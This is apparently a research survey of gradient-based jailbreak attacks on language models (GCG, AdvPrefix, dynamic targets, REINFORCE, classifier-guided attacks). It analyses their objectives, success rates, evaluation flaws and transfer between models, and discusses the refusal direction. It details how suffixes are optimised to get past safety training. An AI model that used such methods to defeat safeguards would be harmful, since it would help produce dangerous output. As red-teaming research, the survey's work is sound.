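Researchers could test this more directly on a fixed set of prompts whose outcomes are already known, including handwritten jailbreaks and prompts found by searches with other objectives. They could compute each version of the loss on every prompt and count how often it ranks a prompt that works above one that fails. If the response pattern constraint makes the search miss many good prompts, the ordinary GCG loss should rank successful handwritten jailbreaks poorly.

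## Objectives without a fixed target response

The guided attack still rewards a single opening. The attacker's real aim is a prompt that makes any harmful answer likely, whatever its wording. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this ideal objective as

L_ideal(x) = −log Σ p(y | x), summed over every harmful answer y

On the purple model, the sum would run over every possible answer that contains the word, and there are far too many of these to compute it. The attacks in this section replace the sum with something computable, and each allows more kinds of answer than a fixed "Sure, here is".

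### Better-chosen openings

Zhu and colleagues first examined why the usual opening fails. They ran GCG 800 times on four models and labelled the answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on every model. A lower loss meant fewer refusals, but more answers that stopped after the opening or turned into something harmless, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. The researchers then wrote the opening into the model's answer, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. Most answers still failed, so even a perfect search for this target would have had poor results.

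AdvPrefix keeps the GCG search but chooses a different opening for each request and model. Language models without safety training write the candidates, and two tests rank them. In the first, the attacker puts the opening into the model's answer, lets the model continue 25 times, and has a judge count the harmful continuations. The second measures how probable the opening already is before any optimisation. The score is

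20 × log(share of harmful continuations) + log p(opening)

Suppose the purple model continues with "purple" in 80% of trials after one opening and 40% after another, and the openings have log-probabilities of −30 and −18. Using natural logarithms, their scores are −34.5 and −36.3, so AdvPrefix ranks the first opening higher even though it is harder to obtain.

In a second version, the target is any of four openings, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of their total probability. If a prompt gives three of the openings probabilities of 2%, 3% and 5% and the fourth almost none, the loss is 2.3. With only the 2% opening as the target, it would be 3.9.

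The table shows the attack success rates for 50 requests, with 20-token suffixes and 1,000 steps of 512 candidates each. Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers, with instructions to reject any that were incomplete or off-topic.

| Model | Usual opening | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
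| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 40.0% |

The researchers used the same judge to help choose the openings, which could favour the method. Gains were similar with three other judges in a related experiment, in which GCG generated the whole 40-token prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request. On Llama-3, the success rate in that experiment rose from 14% to 80% with the researchers' own judge and from 15% to 84% with another, StrongREJECT.

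Replacing one opening with another moves the search region but doesn't necessarily enlarge it. Adding openings enlarges it, because the total probability of four openings is at least that of any one of them, so a prompt that scores well for one still scores well for the set. Adding openings changed the success rate by two points or less on three of the four models, and only Llama-3.1 gained much. Most of the improvement came from finding a good opening rather than from accepting several.

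### Targets that change during the search

AdvPrefix fixes its openings before the search begins. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack that chooses a new target in every round from the model's own answers to the current prompt.

The attack starts each round by sampling 30 answers at a high temperature so that they vary. GPT-4o scores them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. The attack discards answers below a harmfulness threshold, and if none are left, it samples more, up to 100. It uses the first 20 tokens of the best answer as the target for up to ten optimisation steps, then samples again from the changed prompt. If progress stalls, it lengthens the suffix.

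On the purple model, most of the first 30 answers might describe "a colour between the two", while one mentions "a purplish shade". The search then uses the "purplish" answer as its target. The model can already produce this answer, so the search has to change the model's output less than if it had to make "Purple" the first word.

Xiu and colleagues tested 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. With a limit of 300 optimisation steps, their dynamic attack succeeded on 98 to 100% of the requests for each of four models. The best earlier attack, I-GCG, averaged 53%. Without a limit, their dynamic attack reached 100% on all 40 models tested.

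The unlimited result mostly reflects the stopping rule, since the attack continued until the scorer accepted an answer. The number of rounds is more informative. It averaged 1.6 on Llama-3.1-8B and 55 on Gemma-7B, and the hardest request on any model took 926 rounds.

GPT-4o also decided which attacks had succeeded, using the formula

score = 0.4 × harmfulness + 0.15 × (relevance + usefulness + non-refusal + coherence)

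Each part lies between 0 and 1, and a total of 0.6 counts as a success. An answer can reach that total without a high score on all five parts, contrary to what Xiu and colleagues say. One with a harmfulness of zero and full marks on the other four parts scores exactly 0.6. Such an answer may be rare in practice, but one that is only mildly harmful can pass easily.

The attack also benefits from repeated attempts. It generates a test answer in every round, and a request counts as a success if the best answer passes, so 30 rounds give it 30 chances. Beyer and colleagues found that repeated sampling can jailbreak a model even without a suffix. Separating the effect of the changing target from that of the extra samples would require a control that samples and scores as many answers without changing the prompt.

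The rounds printed for one request to Llama-3-8B show how the target changes. In rounds 1, 2 and 6 the chosen target was itself a refusal, although the threshold is meant to exclude harmless answers. In round 8 the model finally produced a harmful sample, and optimising towards it succeeded at once. This supports the claim that a suitable target may become available only after the prompt has changed. It also suggests that the attack depends partly on sampling a harmful response by chance.

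### Rewards over sampled answers

Instead of picking one answer to aim for, an attack can score several and learn from all of them. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* maximises the expected reward

J(x) = E[R(y)], for answers y sampled from p(y | x)

where R(y) is a judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that answer y is harmful. If the judge's estimates are accurate, J(x) is the probability that prompt x produces a harmful answer. This is the quantity the attacker cares about, and it contains no target text.

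The gradient can't pass through the sampling of tokens, so the attack uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning published in 1992. It relies on the identity

∇J(x) = E[R(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

The attack samples several answers and changes the prompt to make each one more probable in proportion to its reward. To reduce noise, it subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward.

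Suppose the purple model gives three answers, "The mixture is purple", "A blend of both" and "I can't name it". Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the first answer earns its reward even though "purple" is its fourth word. The first answer gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and the others each get 0 − ½ = −½. The search then favours token swaps that make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely.

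Early in a search, nearly all samples are refusals with a reward close to zero, so they give the attack little information. The published version therefore replaces a large random sample with up to four chosen answers: the usual affirmative target, extended by the model; one random answer; the answer made of the most probable tokens; and the best harmful answer so far, once there is one. The attack still uses a fixed target to help it get started. Standard GCG is the special case in which the fixed target is the only answer and always has a reward of 1.

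The main experiment used 200 HarmBench requests, 20-token suffixes and 500 steps with 512 candidates. It also tested the objective with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that searches over mixtures of tokens.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed target | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
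| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

In the GCG runs, the HarmBench classifier both supplied the rewards and judged the final answers. Chen and colleagues documented its tendency to accept answers to the wrong request, and the search could have exploited this. The PGD runs provide a partial check because they took their rewards from a different classifier. The success rate still rose on every model, though only slightly on Llama-2.

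On a version of Llama-3 with circuit breakers, the success rate rose from 2% to 23%. Starting the attack from harmful answers it had already obtained from the undefended model gave it better text to aim for and raised the rate to 50%, but this figure covers only requests for which such answers existed.

Two ablations on Llama-3 show that much of the improvement came from reusing a successful answer once the search had found one. Adding a random answer to the fixed target, and then lengthening the target, left the success rate at 34 to 36%. Adding the best harmful answer so far raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable answer raised it to 73%. Reusing answers in this way resembles the changing targets of the dynamic attack.

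GCG uses its objective both to propose token swaps and to choose among them, and the second ablation tested these uses separately. Choosing swaps with the REINFORCE objective worked well even when the gradient used to propose them came from the fixed target. Random swaps also beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when they were chosen using REINFORCE. This fits the earlier evidence that GCG tolerates a poor gradient, and it shows that a fixed target hurts the search mainly when it is used to choose which candidate to keep.

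The paper calls its objective consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. This holds when the judge is accurate and the number of random samples approaches infinity. With four hand-picked answers, the estimate is biased, and the paper leaves the bias uncorrected because the method works anyway. The attack also scores at most the first 128 tokens of an answer, so harm that appears only after that point does not increase a prompt's reward.

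### A classifier's score as the target

*Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *NonTextual Target Attack*, goes furthest in removing text from the objective. The attack searches for a prompt x that maximises S(M(x)), where M(x) is the model's answer and S is the probability that a safety classifier assigns to "unsafe". It does not use an affirmative opening at any stage.

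The answer consists of separate tokens, so gradients can't flow from the classifier back to the prompt. The attack gets round this by alternating between two stages:

1. It takes the model's current answer, usually a refusal, and adjusts the token scores that represent it until the classifier calls the result unsafe. A penalty keeps the new version close in meaning to the original.
2. It adjusts the suffix so that the model's own token scores move towards those of the altered answer, and minimises the squared difference between the two.

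The classifier and the model have different vocabularies, so the attack uses a table of matching tokens to translate the changes from one to the other. It then converts the suffix to text, tests it on the model, and repeats both stages with the new answer. On the purple model, the first stage might change "a colour between the two" to "a purple between the two", and the second would look for a suffix that brings the model's answer closer to that sentence.

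Each iteration therefore has a temporary target that the attacker never writes. The first stage stops at the first version the classifier flags, so this target is a nearby unsafe answer rather than the best one.

Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two stages also solves the original problem. The proof treats prompts and answers as continuous vectors and leaves out the step in which the model picks single tokens. Under those assumptions, if r is the most unsafe answer the model can give and a prompt produces exactly r, then no prompt can do better, which is true almost by definition. The proof doesn't show that the search finds r or a prompt that produces it, or that the prompt still works after conversion to real tokens, where other continuous methods lose much of their progress.

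The attack's reported success rate on AdvBench nevertheless averaged 96.8% across five models and two classifiers, with 20-token suffixes and 100 iterations. An earlier version averaged 71.9% on six models. The search optimised against one of the two classifiers, GPTFuzzer, but did not use the other, the HarmBench classifier.

Huang and colleagues also had three general-purpose language models judge the answers from Llama-3. The table compares the results with the average of the two classifiers. AdvPrompter is an attack that trains a language model to write readable suffixes.

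| Attack | Two classifiers, average | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude | Three language models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31.5% | 43% | 44% | 27% | 38.0% |
| COLD-Attack | 43.0% | 67% | 34% | 32% | 44.3% |
| AdvPrefix | 28.5% | 42% | 43% | 21% | 35.3% |
| AdvPrompter | 52.5% | 56% | 45% | 52% | 51.0% |
| NonTextual attack | 96.0% | 82% | 56% | 64% | 67.3% |

The attack outperforms the other four with every judge, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't overfit to its classifier. But its average falls by 29 points when the judges change, while the other attacks' averages move by less than seven points, mostly upwards. Safety classifiers evidently count many of its responses as successes that other judges don't.

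The fault is probably not specific to GPTFuzzer. When three other safety classifiers guided the search in turn, the success rates on Llama-3 stayed between 95% and 98%. Classifiers trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, which an attack could exploit by maximising any one classifier's score. One answer printed as a success is mostly about baking soda and vinegar, which only fizz when mixed.

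Using a classifier instead of a fixed target response removes the constraint on wording, but the classifier's errors add a constraint that is harder to see. Suppose a classifier for the purple model also flags "violet" but misses "purple" in long answers. The search region would include prompts that only produce "violet", and the attack could stop at one of them. It would exclude prompts that produce "purple" in a long answer, even though these are jailbreaks.

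### Suppressing refusals and matching activations

An attack can also specify what the model should not say. Zhu and colleagues describe two attacks from 2024 that keep an affirmative target and add a penalty for refusals or other harmless answers. REINFORCE similarly pushes the model away from any sampled answer with a below-average reward, but it penalises answers the model is currently giving, while a list of refusal phrases stays the same throughout.

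How much refusal suppression can achieve depends on how attacks on the model fail. In the AdvPrefix experiments with the usual opening, 72% of GCG's attacks on Llama-2 ended in a direct refusal. On Gemma-2 only 4% did, while 85% produced an answer that was incomplete or missed the point of the request. Turning every refusal on Gemma-2 into a success would have raised the success rate only from 11% to 15%. Likewise, penalizing "I can't name it" on the purple model does not prevent the answer "a blend of the two".

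Other objectives target a state inside the model. Zhu and colleagues discuss an attack by Thompson and Sklar that makes the target model imitate a "teacher" model without safety training. The loss compares either the two models' output probabilities or their internal activations as they process the same answer. The attack also tries to elicit "Sure" as the first word, so we can't tell from its overall success rate how much the imitation contributes.

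Imitating a teacher model permits many more answers than a fixed opening does, but Zhu and colleagues see two difficulties. A prompt may be unable to make a safety-trained model behave like the teacher, and then the loss stops falling. If the teacher's answers vary a lot, the attacker also needs many of them to describe its behaviour. Another limitation is that a prompt will score badly if it produces harmful answers unlike the teacher's.

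An attacker could instead push the model's activations away from the refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This objective needs no target text or teacher. It would still have the weakness that Gemma-2 illustrates, because a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer.

### Faster search and wider reach

Huang and colleagues state that dropping the target text greatly expands the search space, but a higher success rate after 100 iterations doesn't establish this. A new objective that leads to the same prompts in fewer steps will also have a higher success rate after 100 iterations, because the search with the old objective stops before reaching them.

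Their own figures suggest that much of the difference comes from speed. After 100 iterations, AdvPrefix averaged 28% on AdvBench, 69 points below the NonTextual attack. With its default settings, which allow a longer search but keep the old objective, AdvPrefix averaged 74%, and the gap shrank by two thirds, to 23 points. COLD-Attack gained much less from a longer search, rising from 48.5% to 54.2% with 2,000 iterations.

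The amount of work in an iteration also varies between attacks. A step of standard GCG tests 512 suffixes against a short target. Ten steps of the dynamic attack involve 30 to 100 sampled answers and calls to GPT-4o. The NonTextual attack runs a second optimisation inside each iteration, yet it took 4.8 hours for a test on Llama-3 that took GCG 42.8 hours. Running time is a fairer comparison if the hardware and code quality are similar.

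The evidence for wider reach is stronger for REINFORCE. One test compared the attacks by running time on 50 requests and gave GCG with a fixed target 5,000 steps, ten times its usual number. On Llama-3, the REINFORCE attacks were ahead for most of the running time. GCG might have caught up eventually, but this is a much stronger test than a shared limit of 100 steps.

In a published example run on Llama-3, the loss on the affirmative target fell at first. At step 17 the model's most probable answer became harmful, and from then on the target loss rose while more of the randomly sampled answers became harmful too. The search had moved towards prompts that GCG would have scored as worse. Some successful answers in the same paper begin with a refusal and then comply, which an affirmative target would penalise heavily. One run and a few examples can't show how common such prompts are, but they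 do show that the new objective accepts some that the old one would discard.

Huang and colleagues also cite the variety of the answers as evidence. On Qwen3, answers elicited by the NonTextual attack repeated one another less than those elicited by GCG, with an overlap score of 0.44 against 0.56. This difference would be expected because GCG targets the same opening every time. The score compares only the answers, and very similar prompts could produce many differently worded answers.

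To separate speed from reach, researchers would have to run both objectives until neither improves. Suppose that after 100 steps a fixed-target attack succeeds on 40% of questions to the purple model, and a new attack on 90%. If the fixed-target attack reaches 90% after 5,000 steps and the new one is still at 90%, the new objective is only faster. If the fixed-target attack levels off at 60% despite many restarts, the new attack succeeds on questions where the fixed-target one apparently can't. Researchers would also have to sample the same number of answers for both attacks and score them with a judge that neither used during the search.

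Even if two attacks had equal final success rates, they might find different prompts. To check, researchers could again use the old loss, this time to score every successful prompt that the new attack finds. They could compare each score with the loss of the old search's starting suffix. GCG would be unlikely to move towards a prompt with a higher loss than that, so a large share of such prompts would be direct evidence that the new attack has wider reach. If nearly all of the prompts had a low loss, the old search could have accepted them too, and the new objective would mainly have made them faster to find.

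## How often optimised jailbreaks work on other models

Jailbreak prompts found by a search on one model can also work on models not used in the search. Published success rates on these other models range from zero to 100%, and they depend at least as much on the target model and the number of attempts as on the search.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimised each suffix on 25 harmful requests at once. They optimised two suffixes against Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third against those two models plus Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They then attached the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent the resulting prompts to five commercial models.

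| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
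| Success with any of these | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The requests alone rarely succeeded, so the suffixes clearly had an effect on every model except Claude 2. The last row gives each request up to four attempts. Zou and colleagues were even more lenient with PaLM-2, checking eight answers to each prompt and counting a success if any was harmful. Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the longer prompt and responded with a request for clarification.

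Zou and colleagues also tracked the transfer rate during one optimisation run on the four source models. It rose in the first half of the run, while the loss was dropping quickly, and fell in the second half. The suffix with the lowest loss on the source models therefore did not work best on other models.

### The 2024 challenge

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer on 13 open models. ("Universal" here means working on many models, not on many requests.) They optimised three suffixes on 25 requests for each of three source-model setups: Vicuna-7B alone and the two combinations of models used to find the 2023 suffixes. They used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the answers to the same requests.

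They reported how much each suffix raised the ASR rather than the ASR itself, which would count harmful answers that a model gives without any attack as transfer. With no suffix, Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 8% of one set of requests and 35% of another, and Koala-7B did so for 32% of each.

Six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation, or safety training on pairs of answers. The average increase was close to zero on all six. Some suffixes transferred to models without this training, such as MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but not to all of them.

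Searching for suffixes on the six models themselves didn't help. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. Even on Llama-2-13B, suffixes optimised on that model raised the attack success rate by only four percentage points on average, or about three answers in 75.

In the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade and colleagues found the same inconsistency with two attacks that don't use GCG. They also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings: 500 steps, 388 new requests, a list of refusal phrases as the judge, and the best of three suffixes. The results were similar on the four models that both papers covered, and the suffixes did not transfer to Llama-2-7B. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Meade and colleagues conclude that the two papers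 disagree because theirs covers more models.

That is convincing for Llama-2-7B but less so for Gemma and Starling, which the repeat left out. The main runs averaged about 1,730 steps, and Zou and colleagues had seen transfer decline within 500 steps. Some of the near-zero results could therefore come from searching for too long.

Preference optimisation may not explain why suffixes fail to transfer. Suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, which had also been trained this way. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with preference optimisation and one without, and found them about equally easy to attack directly. They suggest that the training data or the size of the model may also matter. They claim only that GCG fails to find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist.

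*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* reported a second negative result later in 2024. GCG suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on none of the requests to Llama-2, 1% of those to GPT-4o and 3% of those to Claude 3 Haiku. They succeeded on 10% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported about 34% for both in 2023, using the same dated versions of these models and the same number of requests, 388. The gap may be partly because the later paper judged answers more strictly, adding a language model and a manual review to the check for refusal phrases, and partly because Zou and colleagues reported the better of two suffixes. OpenAI may also have added defences in the meantime, a possibility that Meade and colleagues give as a reason not to rely on results from closed models.

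### Rates for each target model

Newer attacks transfer much better, but only to some models. The table combines results from two papers that used the same 200 HarmBench requests and the same judge. The first two columns show Yang and colleagues' guided attack. The last two show GCG combined with BOSS, Xiao and colleagues' method of many short runs. The column headings give the source model, and a dash means the paper did not test that target.

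| Target | Llama-3, guided | Llama-2, guided | Llama-2, BOSS | Yi-1.5, BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 85.2% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-7B | – | – | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88.2% | 82.3% | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 87.5% | 81.8% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.2% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 76.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 58.8% | 67.0% | 82.2% | source |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | – | 56.7% | 61.0% |
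| Llama-2-7B | 21.0% | source | source | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 13.5% | 16.7% | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 10.7% | 15.8% | 7.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | source | 5.2% | – | – |

Success rates vary far more with the target model than with the model the prompts were optimised on. The prompts worked about as often on Vicuna and Qwen2 as on the model they were optimised on. They worked for fewer than a quarter of requests on Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma and GPT-4.

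Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the only target in the table from 2025 or later, and it is a small, cheap model, so these results give little indication of how the leading models of 2026 would respond. Some successes on the easier targets may come from the opening instruction in the prompts rather than from the search.

### From strict models to lax ones

Yang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which prompts keep most of their success on models with weaker defences and lose most of it on models with equal or stronger ones. They optimised prompts only on two strict models, so they could not test transfer from a weakly defended model to a strict one. Xiao and colleagues tested both directions. With BOSS, prompts optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on 82.2% of requests to Yi-1.5, while prompts optimised on Yi-1.5 succeeded on 17.0% of requests to Llama-2. With plain GCG, the rates were 49.8% and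 6.5%.

The sizes of the feasible regions could produce this asymmetry without any difference in the quality of the prompts. Suppose that a strict purple model A has 10 jailbreak prompts, a lax purple model B has 100, and eight prompts work on both. Of the prompts that jailbreak A, 80% also work on B. Of the prompts that jailbreak B, only 8% work on A. For prompts drawn at random from each region,

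(rate from A to B) ÷ (rate from B to A) = |F_B| ÷ |F_A|

The formula can't be used to estimate real regions, because searches don't draw prompts at random. The attack success rate on a target also includes requests for which the prompt failed on the source model. In the plain GCG runs by Yang and colleagues, prompts optimised on Llama-3 succeeded for 31.5% of requests on Llama-3 and 46.8% on GPT-3.5, so for at least 15% of requests the prompt failed on Llama-3 but succeeded on GPT-3.5.

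An attacker might conclude that strict models make better sources, but the evidence for this is mixed. Xiao and colleagues tested six targets with both sources. Plain GCG averaged 53% on them with Llama-2 as the source and 49% with the laxer Yi-1.5. With BOSS, Yi-1.5 was ahead, at 71% against 66%. Only I-GCG did much better with Llama-2, at 55% against 32%. (The Yi-1.5 results lack real standard deviations, so small differences mean little.)

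The gradient-free search of Nurlanov and colleagues had similar results. With a single source model and up to 20 prompts per request, prompts from Llama-2 and Llama-3 each succeeded on 14.6% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 9.8% each for Vicuna and Qwen-7B. These percentages fit a test set of 41 requests, so the difference would be six successes against four. On GPT-3.5, Qwen-7B was the best source at 70.7%, and Llama-3 tied with Vicuna for last at 51.2%.

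Combining source models had a larger effect. Searching on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen-7B together raised the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 31.7% with Llama-2 alone to 51.2%. But the same combination reached only 12.2% on GPT-4, slightly less than Llama-2 alone. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 raised the GPT-4 rate to 22.0% and lowered the rates on the other two targets. Nurlanov and colleagues report their main results with the best combination for each target, which an attacker could not know in advance.

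A model that resists transferred prompts may still be easy to attack directly, so "strict" and "lax" are rough labels. When the guided attack searched on each model directly, it succeeded more often on Llama-3 than on Llama-2, which suggests that Llama-3 is laxer. The transfer rates were 5.2% from Llama-2 to Llama-3 and 21.0% from Llama-3 to Llama-2, which suggests the opposite. Prompts from Llama-3 also transferred less well to Gemma-7B than to Llama-2, yet in the REINFORCE experiments ordinary GCG succeeded on 63% of requests to a later version of Gemma-7B and only 32% of requests to Llama-2.

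### Why the same baseline gives different results

Researchers usually present a new attack as an improvement over GCG, so the reported improvement depends on how well GCG did in the same paper. Yang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both ran GCG on Llama-2-7B with the same numbers of steps, candidates per step and HarmBench requests, but got very different results. The middle column shows a variant that Yang and colleagues tested, which adds the instruction to begin with the target response but keeps the full target in the loss.

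| Target | GCG, Yang and colleagues | GCG with the instruction, Yang and colleagues | GCG, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 50.8% | 81.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3% | 81.7% | 72.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.7% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.3% | 69.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | 78.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 1.0% | 15.5% | 5.8% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy for Qwen2 and Vicuna, where the standard deviations were between 3 and 8 points. Yang and colleagues optimised 100 tokens, while Xiao and colleagues optimised 20. The templates also differed. Xiao and colleagues apparently used the instruction with GCG too, so their "GCG" results may be closer to the middle column than to the first.

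The guided attack was also shortened from 100 tokens to 20, but it contained the instruction in both papers. Its success rates on Qwen2, Vicuna, Yi-1.5 and Gemma changed by less than four points, so length alone probably did not raise the GCG baseline by 47 points on Qwen2 and 55 on Vicuna. The template is the most likely cause. The shorter prompts may explain why the guided attack's success rate fell by 13 points on Llama-2 itself and by 17 on GPT-3.5.

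Other evidence on length is inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report that 100 tokens worked better than 50 or 20, both for GCG and for their own attack. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better.

The same attack can look like a large or small improvement depending on the baseline. On Vicuna, the guided attack beat GCG by 64 points in the original paper and by 5 points in the rerun. A new attack with a 60% success rate on Vicuna would triple one published GCG baseline and fall short of the other. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable if every method uses the same template. By that standard, BOSS's improvement over GCG, from an average of 52.5% to 69.7% on seven targets, is more informative than any comparison across the two papers.

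Changing the judge can have a similar effect. Rajput and Subramanyam scored three attacks on Llama-2-13B with two judges. SALSA's success rate was 85% with one judge and 97% with the other, the HarmBench classifier. For another attack, Weak-to-Strong, the rates were 28% and 65%.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

A transfer rate can describe one suffix used on every request, a separate suffix for each request, or many suffixes tried on each request. These rates measure different things, even when papers report them all as ASR.

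When all requests share a single suffix, an unlucky search lowers the success rate across all of them. For suffixes optimised on Llama-3 with plain GCG, the success rate on GPT-3.5 had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three runs. If each request has its own search, good and bad runs largely average out.

One suffix optimised on several requests can work better than a separate suffix for each request. When Zou and colleagues attacked Llama-2 directly, separate suffixes succeeded on 56% of 100 requests, while one suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the optimisation. The shared search used more computation because it scored each candidate on several requests. They didn't compare the two approaches on transfer to other models.

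Trying several suffixes per request can't lower the success rate, and how much it raises the rate depends on how much the suffixes' successes overlap. Suppose that each of four suffixes makes another purple model say the word on 20% of questions. If all four work on the same questions, trying all of them still gives 20%. If their successes are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If no two work on the same question, it is 80%.

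Rajput and Subramanyam measured this effect by transferring SALSA's suffixes to Llama-2-13B, a model not used to produce SALSA's training data. The second row of figures shows what would happen if every attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding on every request.

| Suffixes tried per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 5% | 48% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
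| Independent 5% chances | 5% | 54% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The two rows are close, so most of the rise from 5% to 96% comes from making more attempts. At 50 attempts, the measured rate is lower than the rate in the other row, probably because some requests are harder than others and extra attempts on them mostly fail.

With 100 suffixes per request, SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% to GPT-4o. An average success rate of 0.6% per suffix would be enough to produce the GPT-4o result if all requests were equally hard. AmpleGCG-Plus had the same number of attempts, so its results can be fairly compared with SALSA's. It reached 98% on GPT-3.5 but only 1% on GPT-4o, or 22% when its training data also included suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco. SALSA's 100% on Vicuna cannot be fairly compared with GCG's 21%, because SALSA had 100 attempts per request and GCG apparently had one.

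An attacker who can send unlimited prompts and recognise a harmful answer can expect to succeed at roughly the rate reported for 100 attempts. If the developer suspends accounts after a few suspicious prompts, the rate for a single attempt is a better guide.

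## Why some jailbreaks carry over between models

A suffix that GCG finds on one model may work on some other models but not others. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Successful suffixes may push internal activations away from refusal in more than one model. Models may share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways. Or a strong suffix may reduce the harmful request's influence on the computation just before the answer begins.

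Much of the evidence concerns universality (whether a suffix works on many requests) rather than transfer (whether it works on many models). A suffix that makes one purple model say "purple" on 60 of 100 questions but never works on another model is fairly universal but doesn't transfer. Another suffix might work on only one question but on five models, so it transfers without being universal. An explanation of universality therefore doesn't necessarily explain transfer.

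### The refusal direction

At every layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones and took the difference:

r = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests)

They computed this difference for every layer and every template token after the request. The refusal direction is the difference that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

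They tested it by changing the activations of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation x with

x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but without the direction they largely stopped refusing. Adding r had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

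These interventions show that the direction controls refusal, but not that suffixes work through it. To study suffixes, Arditi and colleagues tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen-1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with a random suffix and with the adversarial one. With no suffix or a random one, the activations at the last token stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests.

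### How far a suffix pushes away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. Let a be the model's activation at the end of a request, a_s the activation with a suffix added, and d = a_s − a the change. They define

refusal connectivity = a · r

suffix push = a · r − a_s · r

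orthogonal shift = ‖d − (d · r̂) r̂‖

Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that activation, and orthogonal shift is the size of the change in all other directions. For example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). If a suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

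Ball and colleagues tried each of the 10,000 GCG suffixes per model described earlier on the 99 requests it was not optimised for, which gave 990,000 pairs of request and suffix per model. They call success on these pairs "intra-model transfer", which this report calls universality.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that a pair succeeds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × shift + interaction terms

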